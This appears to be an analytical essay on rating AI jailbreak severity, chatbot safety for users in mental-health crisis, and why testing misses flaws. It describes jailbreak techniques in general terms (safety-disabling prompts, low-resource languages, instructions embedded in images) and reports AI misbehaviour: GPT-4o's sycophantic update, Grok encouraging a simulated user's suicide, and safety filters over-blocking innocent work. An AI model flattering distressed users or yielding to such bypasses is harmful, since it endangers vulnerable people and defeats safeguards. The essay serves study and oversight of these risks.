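One drawback of adding the scores is that a zero on one axis doesn't cancel the others. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4 and a famous jailbreak makes a model recite hacking lessons found in standard textbooks. The jailbreak would score 0 for capability gain but 4 on each of the other three axes, because it covers many kinds of attack, takes no skill and is easy to find online. Its total would be 12 out of 16 even though it doesn't help attackers. The draft avoids this with a rule that if the capability gain is zero, scoring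 stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Assessors can use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed one devastating vulnerability in widely used software, if developers have no quick way to fix the problem, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another. The rule prevents a company from arguing a high score down afterwards, but the company can still influence the calculation, particularly whether the capability gain is scored as zero or one.

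Anthropic gives examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Log4Shell, a third example, shows how the level can change with time. It was a vulnerability in Log4j, a free software component that many other programs use. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, it let attackers run almost any code on an affected system and was present in an estimated 10% of all digital assets. It scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software vulnerabilities.

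Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain over existing tools is large because the attacker now has a way into a great many undefended computers. If the same jailbreak happened today, the gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the vulnerability, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes.

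By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the June bypass CJS-0 too. If the technique could have produced even slightly more than those models, the capability gain would be above zero and the other axes would count. The scale therefore doesn't settle the dispute, but it leaves a question that testers can answer. Anthropic's scale would probably give its lowest grade to the jailbreak that lost the company three weeks of business. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which doesn't make the scale wrong but is a good reason to have somebody else do the scoring.

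### Other proposals and the November framework

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. It wrote them for government officials rather than developers, and it doesn't combine them into a single score. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and choose a proportionate response, ranging from a patch to cutting off public access.

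The most important development since July came in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it has no confirmation that Anthropic helped to write it. The three proposals cover much of the same ground:

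| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How much skill and effort does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Ease of deployment |
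| How easily can other people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Does it work in long conversations and autonomous tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a chatbot may fail when the model has to work through a hundred steps on its own, and an attack on a company's network usually takes many steps. Under the other two proposals, the score for how much of the work the model does would partly reflect depth, but an assessor could easily overlook it.

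The forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope together measure severity, and the two kinds of ease together measure likelihood. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. As in Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain can't get a high rating. The forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and says companies should deal with it through their ordinary security practices.

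The framework isn't ready for use. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that the forum advises against relying on it before then.

### Measuring harm against what attackers can already do

All three proposals depend on a jailbreak's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. There is a strong case for this, because if a search engine gives the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 delays an attacker by about a minute. Engineers who spend a week fixing that jailbreak also can't spend the week on a more serious one. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities to fix them, so Anthropic argues that if many models can already find a particular vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too.

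This reasoning causes problems when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies' models share a weakness, and criminals use each model for 200 break-ins a year, or 1,000 in total. If one company fixes its model, the criminals switch to the other four and the total stays the same. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds no harm, so every assessor scores the weakness at zero and nobody fixes it, even though the five models together make 1,000 break-ins a year possible.

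This could easily happen, because safeguards vary so much. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, using publicly known techniques. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on the weakest model. It spent more than $14,200 on each of the two strongest, one of them Fable 5, without finding any. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity, so it may not work in other areas. An attacker whom Fable 5 turns away can move to a weaker model. If assessors count the help available from that model as part of the baseline, one company's poor safeguards will lower the severity scores of jailbreaks on all other companies' models.

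The baseline also rises as models improve. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, makes attackers 10% more effective than they were with the best earlier tool. An assessor might reasonably call each gain small, but after ten such models, attackers would be about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰).

A partial reply is that attackers don't switch as easily as the example assumes. If one in ten of the criminals using a model gave up instead of moving to another, fixing that model would prevent 20 break-ins a year. A careful assessor would therefore not give it a zero, though 20 is still far fewer than 1,000.

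The better reply is that marginal risk is the right measure, but it is a mistake to apply it to one company at a time. When Anthropic is deciding whether to take its own model offline tonight, it should ask what that would change by itself. When a regulator or an industry body is deciding what every company must fix, it should compare the present situation with one in which they all fix it. In the example, that comparison gives 1,000 break-ins a year instead of none. Officials could find out which weaknesses are shared by trying each jailbreak on many companies' models, as CNAS proposes, and could then require every affected company to act.

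Even if every company fixed its own service, attackers could still use open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7. People can download these models and run them on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies. Kimi is therefore the strongest evidence, among the models Anthropic tested, that the June bypass was minor. GPT-5.5 and the weaker Claude models are less convincing baselines because OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict them.

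The industry hasn't agreed on how to choose the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this an open question, and the baseline in the forum's new framework will move as models change. Assessors could help by publishing each score with its date and a list of the tools they compared, marking which ones companies could still restrict. Anyone could then see whether a zero meant the help was permanently available or only that several companies had the same unfixed problem.

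### What a severity score leaves out

A severity score describes a jailbreak in general, but the harm depends on where people use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems. The same technique might get a rude answer from the chatbot but shut down a factory if used on the model with production access. Kumari cites Microsoft's similar view that an incident's severity depends on consequences such as unauthorised access, not on the technique alone. Srivastava's R-BED framework addresses this by assessing a model together with its tools and permissions. However, an assessor who scores a jailbreak for the whole industry can't know what every customer has connected to the model.

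A severe vulnerability may also cause less damage than people expect. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reports that a US Cyber Safety Review Board review found attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted. At the time of the review, the board knew of no significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure. Log4j's maximum severity score may still have been right, since the alarm may have prompted people to install the fix before attackers reached them. But a high score alone does not predict harm well. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that choosing which software vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random.

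Discoverability is probably the hardest axis to score. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but somebody else may find it independently. Expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. The score can also become outdated if the reporter's notes leak.

It also matters who assigns the score. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer a broader body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already publishes widely used lists of software risks. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complains that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has an interest in companies taking testers more seriously, but the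 companies' interest in low scores seems the greater danger.

### The costs of safeguards and suspensions

Every safeguard blocks some people who mean no harm. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and calls these requests the "safety margin". The margin helps catch more of the dangerous requests that look ordinary. It also means that a minor jailbreak may unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

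The safeguards hinder security professionals most. Until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking, Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems before criminals do. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks also set off the safeguards, according to Resilient Cyber.

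Dangerous requests are so rare that a small increase in the false alarm rate can affect many people. Suppose a model gets 10 million coding requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A stricter filter catches 99 of those instead of 90, but it also blocks 2% of innocent requests instead of 1%. It stops 9 more dangerous requests a day and blocks about 100,000 more innocent ones, or roughly 11,000 for each additional dangerous request it stops. If each of those innocent blocks takes five minutes of a user's time, users lose more than 8,000 additional hours a day.

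The stricter filter may still be worth having if one of those nine requests could lead to an attack on a hospital, but it almost certainly isn't if the nine people can get the same help from another model. Whoever decides has to weigh the filter's marginal benefit against all of its drawbacks. Each false alarm on Fable 5 does less harm than it could, because Anthropic tells the user about the block and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which is less capable but often good enough.

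Safeguards block some work that could have prevented harm. If a programmer can't get help fixing a vulnerability and leaves it in place, an attacker may find it later. Nobody will trace the break-in to a request that a filter refused months before, so this harm is even less likely to appear in the figures than the harm from a jailbreak.

The suspension affected far more people than the filter did, including those who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security. Other Anthropic models stayed available, so most users lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. The Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to find vulnerabilities before attackers could, and none of them got it back for two weeks. Techzine suggests that the episode also frightened OpenAI into releasing its GPT-5.6 models in stages.

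A government can justify suspending a model without being sure that a jailbreak is serious. Suppose a suspension deprives users of 10 units of benefit a day, and a serious jailbreak would do 200 units of harm a day if the model stayed available. Suspension is then worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 5% chance of being serious. An official with a report from a credible partner and no time to test the jailbreak could reasonably estimate a higher chance than that. If tests then lowered the estimate to 1%, the expected harm would fall to 2 units a day, and the suspension should end.

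The length of the suspension is therefore harder to defend than the decision to begin it. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models had the same level of capability. The government was right not to rely on an interested party's claim, but CAISI could presumably have tried the same tasks on a few other models within days, and the controls stayed in place for 18 days. The government may have known something it hasn't made public. It may also have been waiting for the new classifier, in which case the length of the suspension depended mainly on how long the repair took, and little on how serious the jailbreak was.

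A narrower measure might have been less disruptive. When California's regulator lost confidence in Waymo's cars on freeways, it let them keep driving on ordinary streets. The export order covered all uses of Fable 5, although the concern was about cybersecurity. Anthropic might have been able to block most cybersecurity requests for everyone during the testing and leave the model available for everything else. The government might have refused, because this would have relied on the same kind of safeguard that Amazon had just bypassed. But it would have had an option between accepting the risk and shutting off the whole model.

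## Chatbots and users in a mental-health crisis

A chatbot may give a dangerous reply even when the user isn't trying to get around its safeguards, for example when someone who is thinking about suicide describes a bad week. Usually no outsider learns whether the reply helped or hurt. Companies have to report driverless-taxi crashes to a regulator, but there is no similar count for chatbot conversations, so most of the evidence comes from company estimates, simulated conversations and lawsuits.

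### From a small share to a head count

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* put the number at about 1.2 million people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* later put it at more than 1.35 million, based on 900 million users, but NPR used the same share from October 2025, which may have changed since.

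These are people in distress who used a chatbot, whether or not it harmed them. The count is also uncertain, because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users express suicidal intent in a given week. A detector that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 0.075% of everyone else would count about 1.2 million people. About 600,000 of those would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 200,000 real cases.

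### What a score of 91% measures

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 raised its score from 77% to 91% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader decided whether each reply met the company's standards. The remaining 9% does not show that ChatGPT still gives 108,000 people (9% of 1.2 million) a harmful reply every week, because the test used difficult conversations and a reply can fall short of the company's standards without being harmful.

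OpenAI's error rates don't represent ordinary use, as the company itself warns, mainly because it picked conversations that were especially likely to produce bad replies. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes similar tests built around cases that its existing models handled badly. Williams and colleagues found that scores on difficult prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

A reply that falls short of OpenAI's standards isn't necessarily harmful. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which ones were undesirable. The units also differ, since the 9% refers to test conversations and the 1.2 million to people, some of whom may have many conversations in a week.

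The calculated figure could also be too low. A test built from older models' failures works well for checking whether those failures have stopped, but it may not include the situations in which a new model fails.

OpenAI estimates that the share of replies about self-harm and suicide that don't fully meet its standards fell by 65% in real use. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many such replies remain. In 1.2 million conversations, a fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave 42,000 of them, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

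Test scores can differ greatly from results in real use, as *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found with Ash, a chatbot made for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. In 11.27% of its responses to published test questions about suicide, Ash gave the kind of direct answer that the researchers counted as a failure. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found three in which someone mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. They found no such case involving a risk of suicide. The three cases were 0.38% of the conversations that an AI judge had flagged.

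Part of this gap comes from the method. A second safety system ran alongside the model in the real conversations but not in the tests. Clinicians also reviewed only conversations that the AI judge had flagged and the second system had missed, so the real failure rate could be higher.

The test scores are also hard to interpret, because a direct answer isn't always unsafe. On the same questions, GPT-5 gave direct answers 54% of the time, but it answered every question that clinicians considered very low risk and none that they considered very high risk. Ash answered the very-low-risk questions only about 5% of the time, so some of its apparent advantage comes from refusing to answer harmless questions.

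### Independent tests

Newer models respond much better than older ones to people who are openly in crisis. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The recent models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, and they helped users reach other people more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

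Many of the invented users were deliberately difficult, so these percentages, like OpenAI's, are not rates in real use. The comparison between models is more reliable because each model was tested with the same users. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps most people had used.

Not every model has improved. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported how five leading models responded to a simulated user whose delusions grew over 116 turns. According to IBTimes UK, Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, but xAI's Grok encouraged the user's suicide.

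In October 2026, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME on a test by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, each with its own list of what a good reply should do. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, ran 25 models through all of them three times, and a panel of three other AI systems, which the researchers had checked against clinicians' ratings, marked the replies. (One of the three, Llama 4 Maverick, was also the lowest-scoring model in the test, but a panel with entirely different members produced almost the same ranking.)

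The median model met 71.4% of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving practical help:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
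| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least, because an AI system drafted the lists of requirements before clinicians revised them, and its instructions required a disclaimer in every list.

In the result that drew the most attention, models that fully recognised a crisis missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route, which works out at about 2% of the conversations in which the model had fully recognised the crisis. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* wrongly reported that the chatbots offered no useful resources in about 35% of the conversations.

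Meta's models took the top three places, and Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. The top model also benefited from long replies. Its typical reply was more than twice as long as the median model's, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line adds words, but a person in distress may not read a 700-word reply. Neither Meta's stake nor reply length explains why so many models from different companies have the same weaknesses.

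### Failures that recur across models

The most common weakness is missing a danger that the user never states outright. When Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit, tested chatbots as teenagers might use them, every platform missed signs of a crisis that were spread over a conversation. Mpathic, a company whose clients include AI developers, got a similar result from six major models. Its suicide test used 300 role plays of 10–15 turns each, written by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed slowly.

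Chatbots can also fail when the user asks for help with a task. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that it was about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) explains that the same reply may both urge the user to seek support and supply the worrying material. A test that checks only for a helpline number would pass such a reply.

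Models also seem to do worse in longer conversations. In the Scale AI test, they scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single messages, though the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length. The models did not do noticeably better when the danger was more immediate, scoring 70.0% with users who were planning to hurt themselves and 71.9% with those who had begun to act.

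These flaws look systematic rather than random, because each model scored about the same in all three runs. In a follow-up experiment, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models a reply that met a requirement they had missed. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the requirement when told the requirement, but did not choose that reply as the better message when not told. This suggests that the models have a fairly stable preference for a different kind of answer from the clinicians' kind. It doesn't prove that the clinicians' kind is better for users, which would require studying what happens to them afterwards.

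A safeguard can also fail by leaving the user with no reply. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because a filter had blocked the reply. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would count these empty replies as safe too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

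The best-known flaw of this kind came with an ordinary update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model agreed with people far too readily, praising bad ideas, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's tests before release had looked good. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and decided to release it. The company later concluded that several changes to the training had probably combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which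 weakened the influence of the reward that had limited flattery.

Testing the update on more users would not necessarily have exposed its excessive agreement, because people often enjoy being agreed with, so the flaw can raise satisfaction scores. Someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. If 0.15% of them had conversations with signs of suicidal intent, the share OpenAI estimated six months later, that would be about 750,000 people a week. Not all of them would have used the faulty version, and nobody knows how many people it harmed.

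OpenAI caught the flaw quickly because it affected everyday conversations and users posted absurd examples online. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the update had flattered only those users, it might have lasted for months. They would also have been among the least likely to complain.

### Evidence of benefit

Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise have had no professional help. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 40% of American adolescents with major depression had received no treatment. For people without treatment, the right baseline for judging a chatbot may be a search engine or no help at all, rather than a therapist.

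The strongest evidence that chatbots can help comes from trials of products designed for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, so the chatbot accounted for about 3.5 points of the improvement. Stamatis and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of several trials in which conversational AI reduced depression and distress.

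These results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers trained Therabot on therapeutic conversations that experts helped to write, and staff monitored its responses and could step in. Nobody does this for general chatbots, which a user might ask about a recipe and then about dying. Trials like this one also usually exclude people who are actively suicidal, for good ethical reasons, so they provide little evidence about the users at greatest risk.

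The trials are also far too small to detect rare harm. About 100 people used Therabot. Even if it had seriously harmed none of them, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. A chatbot could easily relieve mild depression in most users and still make things worse for a few in crisis.

A product labelled a "mental-health app" is not necessarily as safe as the one tested in a trial. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* rates Wysa, which has 6 million users, "Unacceptable risk" for teenagers, partly because the app celebrated eating-disorder behaviour during tests.

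Much of the evidence that general chatbots help users comes from surveys. Mills Rodrigo mentions one of more than 1,000 young Americans, in which 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental-health advice. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2%. McBain and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, found that about 93% of those who had asked considered the advice helpful. That is encouraging, but people may find advice helpful because it agrees with them. A survey also can't include anyone who has died, and it may miss people who are too ill to answer.

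*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and for personal or impersonal conversations. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may be more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study couldn't show whether they would have been better off without it.

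Chatbots also direct some people to human help. According to UA.News, a researcher at Crisis Text Line, an American support service, told TIME that people have contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots. She added that nobody yet knows how effective these referrals are.

### What lawsuits and case reports can establish

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. Axios reports that other families have since sued OpenAI, Google and other companies, and that Florida has also sued OpenAI.

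A lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, but it can produce excellent evidence. Chat logs can show what a model wrote, whether it offered help, and how its replies changed over the months. A single log is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and sometimes to show how it happened. A court can also order a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which may reveal whether the company knew about the problem.

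It is much harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. NPR describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages in which Rottenberg had told ChatGPT that she was. ChatGPT had urged her to see a professional and to contact 988, the US crisis line. NPR says it is unclear whether she did.

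Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that Sophie would have confided in somebody without the chatbot and might still be alive. This is plausible, and a chatbot that keeps a person from talking to her family could do great harm without writing anything dangerous. But some people would tell nobody even without a chatbot, and we can't tell from Sophie's ChatGPT log what she would have told her friend.

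Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause harm. Families sue after a death, but many harmful conversations never come to light because no relative finds them. Lawsuits also leave out conversations that helped, such as those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to call a helpline. The amount of harm and benefit they miss is unknown.

So many people use chatbots that some deaths will follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 800 million users in October 2025 had the same rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised or lowered that number by 1%, the difference would be 720 deaths, and nobody could detect it by collecting individual cases.

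In August 2026, Diel and colleagues published a review of 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. According to *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, they listed 22 types of harm but found it still unclear how often problems such as excessive agreeableness occur or how they affect users.

### A study that could estimate the net effect

To estimate the net effect, researchers would have to follow people instead of grading chatbots' replies. They could recruit adults who have recently had suicidal thoughts and don't use a chatbot for support, then randomly offer half of them free access to one and suggest they try it when they feel low. Both groups would get the same information about crisis lines and treatment, and nobody would have to give up any other help.

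After a year, the researchers would compare suicide attempts, hospital visits, distress and use of treatment in the two groups. They would count every attempt, whether or not anyone had connected it with a chatbot, just as a taxi fleet's crash rate includes unexplained crashes. They would also have to compare everyone who was offered access with everyone who wasn't, because people who choose to use the chatbot may differ from those who don't in ways that would distort the result.

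Such a study would have to be very large. For the usual standards of statistical reliability, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference that the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 2% of people would attempt suicide within a year without the chatbot, and that using it changes this to 1.6%. If everyone who was offered the chatbot used it and nobody else did, each group would need about 17,700 people. More realistically, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second might use it. The difference between the groups would shrink to 0.16 percentage points, and each would need about 113,000 people. Deaths are rarer still, so the study would have to rely mainly on attempts and hospital visits.

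Some people would object to encouraging anyone in crisis to use a product that may be dangerous. An independent board could stop the study if either group was clearly doing worse, and staff could contact participants who seemed to be in immediate danger. But these precautions would make participants safer than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate the harm a chatbot does without them.

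When a company improves its safeguards, it could run a cheaper experiment by giving the new version to a random half of its users first. More than a million people are in crisis each week, so the company could easily find enough participants, but it would need their consent to link their accounts to health records. The experiment would show whether the new version is safer than the old one, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

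Researchers could also study outages, when millions of people lose access to a chatbot at once. They could compare calls to crisis lines and emergency visits during those hours with the same hours in other weeks. This would measure only the effect of losing a chatbot suddenly. Someone who depends on one may have a terrible night without it, even if they would have been better off never using it.

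## Why testing misses flaws and how they are found and fixed

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw did well in tests before release. Passing a test shows only that the version tested behaved acceptably in the situations the testers tried, by the measure they used. If any of these differs from real use, testing can miss a flaw.

### How flaws pass tests

Testing often misses a flaw because nobody has tried the situation that triggers it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models. They found that 81% check only for risks the designers had defined in advance, such as known jailbreaks. Only two of the benchmarks explored kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

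*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that the harms that safety testing misses are concentrated in languages other than English and in countries outside the West. It compares this pattern to the failures of pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, which can give falsely reassuring readings for people with dark skin. In each historical case it examines, the remedy came from people outside the original group of testers.

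Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Microsoft model whose safety training was only in English, and its refusals held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. However, those languages all have plenty of text for models to learn from. Bengio and colleagues note that people can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data.

A test can also cover the relevant situation but measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

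Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates, which usually treat all failures alike. Suppose one model insults the user in 10 test conversations out of 1,000, and another recommends a fatal dose in 5. The second model fails half as often but is far more dangerous.

Testers may also examine a language model on its own, before a company connects it to people's email and files. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat has this kind of access. Business customers can label an email confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing it. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was using such emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

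Other folders seem to have been unaffected, so a tester who tried the rule on a confidential email in the inbox would have concluded that it worked. Testing the language model alone would not have found the fault, because it lay in the software that controlled what the model could read.

Customers reported the bug on 21 January, Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix followed that month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Ada Derana's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* reports that Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That makes the flaw less serious than a leak to outsiders, but customers had relied on a protection that wasn't working.

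Finally, an update can bring back a fault that developers had fixed, which programmers call a regression. Regressions are hard to avoid in a language model because the same internal numbers affect many behaviours, so training that changes one can disturb another, as happened in the experiment with warmth. If a developer stops a chatbot from recommending a wrong dose in March and retrains it in June to give shorter answers, the wrong dose may return. The developer can catch this by keeping the test from March and running it before every later release.

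### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide some evidence about what happens when products reach the market with little testing. Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the United States reach it through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require the maker to test the device on patients first.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with official recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, many of them several times. Of the 182 recalls in total, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

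The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after Lee and colleagues adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. They suggest that clearance may overlook early failures. But a maker that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways, so the study itself may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also had to rely on published reports of validation, and they couldn't count flaws that makers fixed with an update and never labelled as recalls.

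A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support. It covered 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. However, software sold as part of a physical device was recalled much more often than software sold alone (12.1% compared with 2.1%), and the gap between devices with and without a study shrank once the researchers adjusted for such differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could easily be zero.

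Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device had come up for 31 devices, 12 of which manufacturers had recalled. Testing the software on stored scans can't reveal these problems, because no doctor or nurse is involved.

### What red-teaming misses

Red-teaming can catch some of what fixed tests miss, because people can follow up on anything odd they notice. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the instructions appeared across a picture.

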